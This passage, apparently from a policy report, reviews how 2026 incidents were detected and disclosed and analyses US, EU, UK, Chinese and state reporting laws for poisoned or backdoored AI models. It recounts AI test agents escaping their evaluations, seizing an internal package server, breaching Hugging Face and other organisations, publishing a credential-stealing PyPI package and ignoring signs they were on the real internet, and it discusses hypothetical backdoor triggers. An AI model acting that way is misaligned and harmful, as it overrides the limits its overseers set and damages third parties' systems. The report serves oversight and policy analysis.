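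This early, incomplete notice contained the facts most useful to a hospital that had downloaded a model that weekend. Later findings mostly confirmed it. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test. But the agents had got further into the software supply chain than users could have guessed from the notice. OpenAI reports that they modified a private source-code repository and proposed a change to the code. The change never reached a release, but if it had, it could have reached anyone who installs Hugging Face's software.

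### What OpenAI already had in its files

On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not whose. It suspected either a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed or an open-weight model that had none. OpenAI could have identified the source, and it had been collecting relevant evidence for weeks:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission.
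- On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory, a service inside OpenAI that supplies software packages. OpenAI rebuilt the service and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw the next day. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

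OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the agents' message board or what it meant, although another team had seen such activity in May. The company's technical report concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), by the news site Axios, says that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

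The table gives 19 July as OpenAI's detection date because an alert that day started the investigation that led to Hugging Face. This date is generous to the company, because its responders had looked into similar agent behavior in the same kind of test 22 days earlier. That information did not get from one team to another within OpenAI.

### How two investigations became one

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the public notice, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Neither company realised that OpenAI's agents were the intruders.

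The alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems came two days later. Agents were still taking over machines there, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion into its own systems. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

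The two companies found the connection by comparing credentials, an account name and a server name. If Hugging Face already had the server name on 17 July, exchanging these details that day could have revealed the connection three days sooner. A customer asking about its own data had no obvious reason to start such an exchange.

OpenAI needed the stolen credentials and the server name from Hugging Face to recognise its own agents in the attack. Hugging Face needed OpenAI to tell it that the intruder was a test somebody could switch off. Without that information, it had to plan for an unknown attacker who might return or sell what they had taken.

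JFrog had to learn of the flaws in Artifactory before it could repair them for its other customers, and OpenAI reported the first one within a day of opening the July incident. On 9 July, the agents began running commands inside an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public, and they used it as a base for the attack. Reuters reported this 19 days later, on 28 July, according to Forlini. The same day, OpenAI (2026) updated its 21 July statement to say that its models had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services during the incident, and that it was still notifying the services' owners. It didn't name the services or give the dates of the notices.

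The two sides' accounts don't agree completely. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* cites a Reuters report whose sources said that OpenAI recognised its agent only after reading Hugging Face's notice, and that the companies didn't discuss the hack until around 20 July. OpenAI credits its own monitoring and said the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies", but didn't specify any. Both accounts could be largely true. The alert led OpenAI's staff to the credentials, and the public notice gave them an incident to connect with that finding.

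OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Their review covered the period from 26 June to 13 July, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 July as the start date. On either account, the period ended before OpenAI's alert and its first contact with Hugging Face. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated. The evidence for the dates from 17 to 20 July therefore comes largely from the companies involved.

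### An hour for the package, months for its source

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began a review on 23 July and found the first incidents the next day. Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests that were meant to involve fictional targets. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July.

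In one of these incidents, the model Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public index most Python programmers install software from. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, according to AI Incident Database's *Cybersecurity AI systems*. It stole credentials from one of them, a security company's scanner, and the model used those credentials to gain further access.

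PyPI's automated defences removed the package, as AI Incident Database's *Anthropic Research Model Reportedly Scanned 9,000 Targets and Compromised Real Company's Application* (2026) records. The removal was quick, but the owners of machines that had already run the package still needed a warning, and Anthropic didn't yet know there was a problem.

State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that the earliest of the three incidents dates from April and that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic took between 85 and 114 days to find that first incident, depending on the day in April it occurred. It already had records of the tests, and it found the incidents within a day of starting to look. Finding them sooner would have required someone to read the transcripts, but hardly any better detection technology.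 In a later assessment, Anthropic reports that its models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, so an operator can't count on such a model to raise the alarm.

### Two packages that human attackers compromised

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two poisoned versions on PyPI that collected passwords and access keys from any machine that installed them. A programmer noticed because a mistake in the malicious code made it keep starting copies of itself until his computer ran out of memory. He reported the attack publicly, and PyPI blocked the versions within hours.

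The theft might have gone on for much longer if the attackers had written better code. The maintainers believed that the attackers had got in through Trivy, a security scanner the project used when building its software. The compromise of Trivy had become public several days earlier. If the maintainers were right, they either hadn't finished acting on that warning or hadn't realised that it applied to them.

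In December 2022, the experimental "nightly" version of PyTorch, a library for building and running AI models, depended on a package called torchtriton. Over the holidays, an attacker put a malicious package of the same name on PyPI, and the standard installation tool installed it instead of the genuine one. According to the PyTorch team's notice, people who installed the nightly version on Linux with that tool between 25 and 30 December could have received the malicious package, which sent out files and login keys from their machines. The team learned of it on 30 December and published a warning and removal instructions by the following day.

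In both cases, as with open-weight models, public notice was also the practical way to notify those affected.

### The breach that OpenAI kept to itself

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. Executives told staff that April but nobody outside the company, and the public found out when the New York Times reported the breach on 4 July 2024. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023*, executives kept the breach private because the hacker hadn't obtained information about customers or partners, and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so they didn't regard it as a national security threat. They reportedly didn't tell the FBI either.

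The first reason is a fair argument against notifying customers whose data was untouched. The second is weaker, because it depends on OpenAI's own judgement of who the hacker was, which it gave the FBI no chance to check. An intelligence or law enforcement agency might have known of similar break-ins at other AI companies, a pattern that one company's staff could not have seen.

### Which delays a deadline would have shortened

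Detection took most of the time in the 2026 cases. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incident and three days to tell the victims. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. LiteLLM's users and maintainers warned others within hours of discovery, and Hugging Face publicly disclosed its intrusion about three days after stopping it.

A law requiring notice within three days of discovery would therefore have changed little in these cases. It would have made a great difference to the 2023 breach, which stayed secret for more than 14 months after the staff meeting, but only if the law covered the theft of technical information. By the executives' account, a law that covered only personal data would not have applied.

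The Australian Medicare portal breach falls somewhere in between. It was not a supply-chain attack, but both detection and disclosure were delayed. The unauthorised access happened in June and was discovered in August, so detection took one to three months. The government heard about it on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after discovery. A three-day reporting deadline would have brought that forward by at least a week. The dates alone don't show whether the reporting delay came from a decision to keep quiet or from slow checking.

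Whether a reporting deadline would have helped is harder to judge for the OpenAI incident of June and July 2026, because it depends on what counts as discovery. If the deadline ran from when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, it would not have helped. If it ran from a control incident inside the company, a three-day deadline would have fallen on 30 June for the first alert and on 8 July for the takeover of Artifactory, both before the break-in. With a 15-day deadline, the report on the first alert would have been due on 12 July, halfway through the attack.

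California already gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report certain safety incidents. A state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) also concludes that existing state laws arguably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, partly because most of the incidents those laws list involve actual physical harm or very large losses.

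Even a report on 8 July wouldn't have stopped the agents by itself. OpenAI's staff had examined the evidence and allowed testing to resume, and an official reading the report might have agreed with them. But whoever collected the facts for the report might have found the team that had seen the same behaviour in May. The authority would also have had OpenAI's server name on file when Hugging Face reported an intrusion a few days later. If the authority's staff had compared the two reports, they could have told both companies before 20 July. This assumes that OpenAI included the name and that the authority had people to search for it.

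Public disclosure also helped organisations detect break-ins. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, and three organisations learned of break-ins that two of them had missed entirely. A confidential report from OpenAI to an authority would not have had this effect unless the authority had passed on a warning.

### The incidents that nobody can count

These cases can't show how long a typical incident takes to be found and disclosed, because the table includes only disclosed incidents. It omits attacks that victims never notice. It also omits attacks that victims notice and conceal, unless a journalist finds them, as happened with the 2023 breach. Reuters also linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May 2026, which Mission Local describes as previously undisclosed.

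The sample of recent incidents is also biased towards short delays. If an attacker poisons a package in September 2026 and nobody notices for two years, a count made in October 2026 will miss that attack but include those from the same month that were found quickly. The true average delay is therefore probably longer than the average calculated from these dates, though nobody can say by how much.

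Every attack in the table involved stolen credentials, malicious code or unauthorised access to a computer system, all of which can leave traces in ordinary logs. None involved a confirmed backdoor in a model's weights, perhaps because such backdoors are rare outside laboratories or because the ones in use have gone unnoticed. The short delays for malicious packages therefore offer little guidance on how long it would take to find a backdoor in a model's weights.

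## What general cybersecurity law requires

A deadline helps only if the rest of the law applies to the company and the event. A reporting duty has seven parts, and a gap in any of them can stop the information:

- **Who has to report.** The law may name the hospital, the model's developer, both or neither.
- **The reporting trigger**, the event that starts the duty.
- **When the clock starts.** It could run from the break-in, its discovery or a later decision that it was serious.
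- **What the report must contain.**
- **Who receives it.**
- **Who else may see it**, such as other agencies, customers or the public.
- **What silence costs.**

The laws below cover computer systems in general, and their drafters mostly had break-ins, stolen data and outages in mind. (Laws written for AI developers are a separate matter.)

### The US law for critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Congress left CISA to define who must report and which incidents count. The agency published its proposal as *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), and the law gave it 18 months from then to issue a final rule.

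CISA missed that date, and then a target of September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still open on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). Mondaq's *Last Call For Public Comment On DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the government has not released the text, so outsiders don't know what CISA has changed. National Law Review (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. Until it does, reporting to CISA is voluntary for most companies, though federal civilian agencies already have to report.

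The details below therefore come from the 2024 proposal. CISA held public meetings on it in June 2026. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, the lawyers Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) say they expect targeted clarifications but no substantial change to the requirements.

The duty would apply to an organisation in any of 16 critical infrastructure sectors if it is too big to count as a small business or meets one of several other criteria. CISA estimated that this would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The criteria cover hospitals with at least 100 beds, companies that knowingly supply information technology to the federal government, and companies that develop and still maintain software with direct access to computing resources, among others. The software criterion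 could cover the maker of a library that loads AI models onto a server's processors. It less clearly covers someone who publishes only weights, since a file of numbers may not be software.

### The four impact tests

A "cyber incident" in the proposal is an event that actually jeopardises, without lawful authority, an information system or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information on it. The organisation has to report the incident if it leads to any one of four results:

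1. **A substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability** in the organisation's systems. Whether a loss is substantial depends on its type, volume, impact and duration. A large theft of patient records would normally qualify.
2. **A serious impact on the safety and resiliency** of its operational systems and processes. CISA's examples include the disruption of emergency calls.
3. **A disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods or services.** One of CISA's examples is a small hospital that can't operate because ransomware has hit the company that supplies its medical-records software.
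4. **Unauthorised access through a supplier.** The attacker gets into the organisation's systems or non-public information by way of a compromised cloud company, managed service provider or data host, or through a supply-chain compromise.

The fourth test does not use the words "substantial" or "serious". CISA explains that an attack through a supplier can do great damage nationally even if each victim suffers little, and that the agency needs to see how far such an attack has spread. Congress had in mind the SolarWinds attack, in which customers installed a tampered update to a network-management product. Under the proposal, a company that finds an intruder who came in through such an update must report the intrusion even if no data seems to be missing.

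A failed attack meets none of the four tests. If antivirus software isolates a malicious file before it can run, the company does not have to report it. A hospital whose scanner blocked a model file containing malicious code could therefore choose not to report it, even though other hospitals might be downloading the same file that day.

The proposal also exempts incidents that someone causes in good faith at the request of the system's owner, such as an authorised penetration test that goes wrong. The exemption would not apply if a company's AI agent left its test environment and broke into somebody else's computers, because their owner never asked for a test.

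### A poisoned model and no intruder

Suppose the hospital has downloaded the altered model that leaves allergies out of summaries when given a trigger phrase. Nobody has entered the hospital's network, and no records have left it.

The fourth test doesn't apply because it requires unauthorised access, and the attacker here gains none. CISA uses NIST's definition, which covers access without permission to a network, system, application, data or other resource. If the same file had also contained code that let the attacker into the server, the hospital would have had to report the incident whatever the scale of the damage. The proposal is therefore clearest about malicious code, which is also what defenders find most easily.

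The first test depends on the meaning of integrity. CISA again uses NIST's definition, which is guarding against "improper information modification or destruction" and ensuring that information is authentic. Two things on the hospital's server might have lost their integrity.

The hospital's lawyer could argue that nobody has modified the model, because the attacker altered the file somewhere else before it was downloaded and it has not changed since. One could reply that a file falsely presented as a reputable developer's work is not authentic. But this reply fails if the model was already poisoned when the developer released it, because the file is then authentic.

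The other is the patient's information. If the assistant writes its summary over the allergy field in the record, it has improperly modified that record in the ordinary sense of the words. If the summary only appears on a screen, the record still lists the allergy and the argument is weaker. Language models also leave things out of summaries when no attacker is involved, and hardly anyone would call each omission a cyber incident. This omission would be different because somebody planted it "without lawful authority".

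Other parts of the proposal support reporting. An incident can meet the first three tests "regardless of cause", and CISA lists supply-chain compromise among the causes. It defines this as a cyber incident in a system's supply chain that an adversary can or does use to jeopardise the system or the information it processes. CISA says it wants to avoid a "blind spot" for incidents that begin in somebody else's product. Reporting backdoored models would serve that aim well. However, in discussing the definition, CISA gives microchips, operating systems and code libraries as examples of supply-chain items and does not mention training data or weights.

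The hospital would still have to decide whether the loss was substantial. It probably would be if the wards had received bad summaries for six months, but probably not if there had been only one during a trial.

The second test may suit a hospital better. NIST defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death or injury, among other harms, and one of CISA's examples is an incident that noticeably increases the potential for a release of hazardous chemicals, even if none escape. By analogy, a model that noticeably raises the chance of giving a patient the wrong drug should count before anyone is hurt. But the event has to be a cyber incident before any of the four tests applies, so the argument about integrity still matters here.

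On balance, the proposal's wording supports a duty to report once the poisoned answers have affected patient care on more than a trivial scale. A cautious hospital would report, but one that preferred not to could reasonably argue that it had no duty to. CISA could remove that argument by adding a poisoned model to the examples in the final rule.

If the hospital's staff find a backdoor's trigger phrase before anyone has used it, they probably don't have to report it, because CISA reads the law as requiring an actual impact. Yet this is when a warning would most help the sister hospital and everyone else running the model.

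### From the 72-hour clock to the penalty

The 72 hours start when the organisation "reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred, so the months during which a backdoor goes unnoticed don't count. The hospital doesn't have to prove sabotage. If the cause is unknown, a reasonable belief that somebody may have acted without lawful authority is enough, provided that the incident meets one of the tests. A trigger phrase that works every time would support that belief far better than a scanner's flag alone. If the hospital is certain that the model picked up the fault by accident in training, it has no duty to report.

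A ransom must be reported within 24 hours of payment, even if the attack itself was too small to report. This duty depends on a narrow definition of ransomware, which covers threats to interrupt a system or compromise its data. CISA says a threat to leak stolen information does not count by itself. So if a thief copied the hospital's tuned model and demanded money not to publish it, the payment would not be reportable as a ransom, but the theft might still be reportable as a substantial loss of confidentiality.

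The hospital sends the report to CISA through an online form. The report identifies the hospital and the affected systems, describes any unauthorised access, and gives the dates when the incident began and when the hospital detected it. For a poisoned model, the start date may be unclear. The hospital can leave out what it doesn't yet know, but it has to send further reports promptly as it learns more, until the incident is over.

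On 9 November 2026 CISA also introduced a more detailed form for voluntary reports. According to MeriTalk, the form has fields for whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, and it records the attacker's behaviour in standard terms so that CISA staff can connect similar reports. A poisoned model with no intruder does not fit well into any of these categories.

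A company that already reports to another federal agency could skip the report to CISA if the other report is similar enough and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. Fein and colleagues note that the proposal identified no existing requirement that would qualify. They also list two protections for reports: an exemption from freedom-of-information requests and a ban on using their contents for regulatory enforcement.

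Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* explains that CISA could compel information from a company it suspects of failing to report. CISA would first request the information and then could issue a subpoena. The proposal includes penalties for false statements but no automatic fine for failing to report. State and local government bodies are exempt from this enforcement, so a hospital that is part of a county government would have to report but would face none of these sanctions if it didn't. CISA would also need a reason to suspect an unreported incident, and outsiders would see very little to suggest that a model had been poisoned.

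The largest gap for AI supply chains concerns suppliers. CISA states that a service provider doesn't have to report an incident merely because it harmed the provider's customers. The provider has to report only if it meets the criteria itself and the incident affects its own operations seriously enough, which may include the cumulative effect of its customers' problems. If a company discovers that it has distributed a poisoned model to 300 hospitals, but its own systems are running normally, it doesn't have to tell CISA. Each hospital may have a duty to report, but none of them knows the model is poisoned. Fein and colleagues advise companies to require prompt notification in their contracts with suppliers, but this doesn't help a hospital that got its model from a public download page.

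### European duties for makers and users

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers companies that make digital products. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, including for products already on sale, and most of its other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. NIS2 (Directive 2022/2555) covers organisations that run important services, such as hospitals. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write it into national law, and many were late, so a hospital's exact duties depend on its country.

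The table sets these two laws beside the US securities rule, which has applied to listed companies since December 2023.

| Part of the duty | Cyber Resilience Act | NIS2 | US securities rule (Form 8-K, Item 1.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to report | Manufacturers of software and connected hardware on the EU market | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including health care and cloud computing | Companies listed in the US; foreign ones follow a separate form |
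| Reporting trigger | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors |
| Clock | 24 hours from awareness for an early warning; 72 hours for a fuller notice | The same | Four business days after the company decides that the incident is material |
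| Contents | The product, the nature of the flaw or incident, and remedies; a final report later | Severity, impact and suspected cause; a final report within a month of the fuller notice | Nature, scope, timing and material impact |
| Recipient | The national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The national incident response team or regulator | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
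| Who else may see it | Teams in other EU countries; the maker must also inform affected users | Other affected countries; in some cases customers and the public | Everyone |
| Cost of silence | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | Maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most important organisations | SEC enforcement |

The Cyber Resilience Act fills much of the gap that CIRCIA leaves around suppliers. If an attacker alters a model inside hospital software, the company that makes the software must warn the authorities within a day of finding out and must also inform affected users. Article 14 counts an incident as severe if it is "capable of" harming the product's ability to protect the integrity of important data or functions, so a dormant backdoor could qualify before anyone has used it.

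The other reporting trigger, an actively exploited vulnerability, is narrower. It requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a real system without the owner's permission, so a researcher's laboratory demonstration would not be enough.

But the Act may not cover a model distributed by itself, such as a file of weights on a download page. It defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code", and weights are numbers. If a model is built into a records application, it is part of a product, and the application's maker is responsible for it. The Act also excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules, so an assistant that a manufacturer sells for diagnosis could fall outside it.

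NIS2 covers the hospital itself, at least if it is a large one like Saint-Luc in Belgium. Its definition of an incident includes an event that compromises the integrity of data or of "the services offered by" an information system. A summary service that leaves out allergies fits this definition more easily than it fits CIRCIA's. An incident that could cause considerable damage to patients is significant even if no patient has yet been harmed. Once a European hospital understood that its assistant had been poisoned, it would therefore struggle to justify not reporting it.

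### The US securities rule

The SEC's rule is instead meant to inform investors about incidents that could affect a company's value. Its four-day reporting deadline starts when the company decides that an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must decide without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. It can therefore report weeks after finding the intruder and still comply, if it had good reason to take that long.

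The rule covers information systems that a company uses but doesn't own, so it can apply to an attack on a supplier. The theft of a listed AI company's most valuable weights would very likely be material. A backdoor in a free model that the same company uses for a minor internal task probably wouldn't be, even if the model were dangerous to others.

The public filing wouldn't help defenders much, because the company can leave out technical details that would interfere with its response, such as the checksum and the trigger phrase. The US Attorney General can also delay a filing that would endanger national security or public safety.

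### British and Chinese rules

In the UK, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 apply to operators of essential services, including parts of the health service, and to certain digital services such as cloud computing. An operator of an essential service must tell its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of an incident that significantly affects the service's continuity. The regulator can fine it up to £17 million for serious failures. If a poisoned AI assistant keeps running but gives bad summaries, the incident might not meet this reporting threshold because it might not interrupt the service. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend reporting to incidents that could have a significant impact, require a first notice within 24 hours and apply the duties to managed service providers.

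China's deadlines are much shorter. Under measures in force since 1 November 2025, an operator of critical information infrastructure has one hour to report a relatively serious incident to its sector's regulator and the police. Most other network operators have four hours to report to the provincial internet authority. The definition covers harm to data and business applications from attacks, flaws or malfunctions, so a hospital would not have to establish that anybody had tampered with its model. Only large incidents must be reported, such as a leak of personal data about more than a million people. Operators must also require their security and maintenance contractors to tell them promptly about incidents the contractors detect. Those who conceal an incident face penalties under China's existing cybersecurity laws.

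### Who falls outside

**Volunteer maintainers.** The Cyber Resilience Act exempts people who publish free software without making a business of it. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter reporting duties and face no fines. Read literally, CIRCIA's proposed criterion for companies that maintain certain software could also cover a group of volunteers, but it is doubtful that an informal group is an organisation "in a critical infrastructure sector". A volunteer who finds a malicious release in their own project can usually decide alone whether to tell anyone.

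**Dataset curators.** A collection of text isn't computer code, so it is probably not software under the Cyber Resilience Act. Many curators work at universities, and the proposed CIRCIA rule covers US universities that take part in federal student-aid programmes. Such a university would have to report a break-in that substantially corrupted a dataset on its servers. If the curators had instead collected an attacker's public web pages, there would have been no break-in, and the university's systems would still be working normally.

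**Model hubs.** Under CIRCIA, a large US site that hosts models may well have to report an intrusion into its own systems. A poisoned model uploaded through the normal upload page does no damage to the site, so it would rarely meet the tests for reporting. The Cyber Resilience Act's preamble says that hosting products on an open repository does not in itself amount to supplying them on the market. These limits leave out the hub, which is the organisation best placed to recognise that one bad file has reached many users and perhaps the only one with a record of the downloads.

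**Foreign suppliers.** Fein and colleagues say it remains unclear whether CIRCIA will apply to organisations outside the US. The Cyber Resilience Act does apply to foreign manufacturers that sell in the EU, but a fine has little effect on a publisher with no staff, customers or assets there. The supplier may also have competing duties at home. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days, and have barred researchers from giving undisclosed details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If those rules extend to model weights, which is uncertain, a researcher in China who found a flaw in a Chinese model could tell its developer but not a Belgian hospital that runs it.

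## What AI developers must report

General cybersecurity law often does not cover a company that has distributed a poisoned model while its own systems run normally. California, New York and the European Union have laws aimed at AI developers, which might have filled this gap. The California and New York laws set short reporting deadlines, but they require developers to report tampering with a model's weights only after someone has been hurt.

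### What counts as an incident in California

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- **Tampering with weights or theft of them.** Someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
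- **Catastrophe.** Harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.
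- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or suffers an injury.
- **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Suppose a spy copies the weights of a leading developer's unreleased model. The developer doesn't have to report the theft under the weights heading, because nobody has died or been injured. For the same reason, it doesn't have to report an intruder who plants a dormant backdoor. The duty begins with the first injury, and by then thousands of people may have downloaded the altered file.

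The other headings don't help much. Only the deception heading requires no actual harm. A lawyer might argue that it covers a backdoored model that behaved perfectly in safety tests, but a model whose backdoor hasn't been triggered isn't clearly deceiving anyone. The heading also requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which a backdoor that drops allergies from patient summaries doesn't create.

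Even if someone is injured, some kinds of interference may not fit the weights heading, because it covers only unauthorised access, alteration or theft. When an attacker plants poisoned text on web pages and the developer trains on it, the developer, not the attacker, alters the weights. Licences for open-weight models usually let anyone download and modify them. A stranger who tunes a backdoor into a downloaded copy and uploads the result may have broken other laws, but it is hard to call the alteration of that copy unauthorised.

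Many models that hospitals run are also too small to fall under SB 53's reporting requirement. DeepSeek, which made the model that Saint-Luc's server can run, reports that V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly one-thirtieth of California's threshold. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller general-purpose models but doesn't require it.

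### Fifteen days and a short form

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Read literally, the 24-hour duty applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident, so if weights are altered, someone must already have been hurt before the shorter deadline can apply, even if other people are at imminent risk.

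The law requires the report to give the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It does not require a checksum, a trigger phrase or a list of affected organisations, so a developer could file a complete report on time without giving the state anything a hospital could use to check whether it was affected.

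Reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary without company names. Members of the public, which would include hospitals, can file reports too, but the office has to review only those from developers.

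The act sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. The penalty applies to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for one violation can't exceed 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the act sets no civil penalty if they don't.

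Large developers can unintentionally widen their own duties through the safety frameworks they must publish. A framework must cover, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased weights and responds to critical safety incidents. Violating it carries the same penalty as failing to report. If a developer's framework promised to tell the state about any theft of weights, the Attorney General could presumably enforce that promise even for thefts the reporting duty doesn't cover.

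SB 53 also protects certain employees who speak up, and it defines an incident more broadly for this purpose. The broader definition also includes tampering with weights that causes property damage or loss, and it covers models below the frontier threshold. It helps determine which employees are protected but doesn't expand the developer's duty to report. An employee who knows of a silent theft is protected for a disclosure only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the disclosure reveals a serious danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act.

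On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations that would extend disclosure to loss-of-control events such as the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists wider incident reporting alongside mandatory independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. The change, which the legislature would have to pass, would cover incidents that SB 53 now misses because nobody was hurt. It wouldn't necessarily cover a human thief who copies weights, since the developer's model didn't cause the theft.

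The same week, the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. As the Los Angeles Times describes it, the case is not about a missed reporting deadline.

### New York's 72 hours

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 counted the theft or escape of a model's weights as a reportable safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, even if no one had yet been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended act largely copies California's definitions, including the condition that the theft or escape of weights counts only if someone is hurt.

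New York requires much the same reports, but within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline makes no difference for a backdoor that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Developers report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois has its own measure for frontier developers, SB 315. The duties in California's SB 53 are in addition to those under other laws, so a company that has reported to California still has to check what Illinois and New York require.

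### The European Union's five-day deadline

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places the main duty on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's but about three times DeepSeek V3's estimated training total. Article 55 requires these developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt them. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

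The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. On this definition alone, a developer could argue that a theft of model weights with no visible effects isn't a serious incident.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, makes that argument harder. It is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. It sets deadlines for the initial report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

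- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The developer then updates its report at least every four weeks and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The five-day category doesn't require injury, so it covers a spy copying a model and, very probably, an intruder altering one. It is less clear whether poisoned web pages count as a security breach. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must still report without undue delay but has more room to dispute what counts as serious.

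The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, which cover a bank's credit-scoring system but probably not a hospital assistant that only drafts letters. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system generally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died, and two for widespread or critical-infrastructure incidents. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. This could help with a poisoned model, because a company that supplies the system to many banks or hospitals would learn of harm at one of them. But the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

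### What Washington has asked for since October 2026

The US federal government has no reporting law written for AI developers, but in October 2026 it began asking them for reports. The steps below vary widely in legal force.

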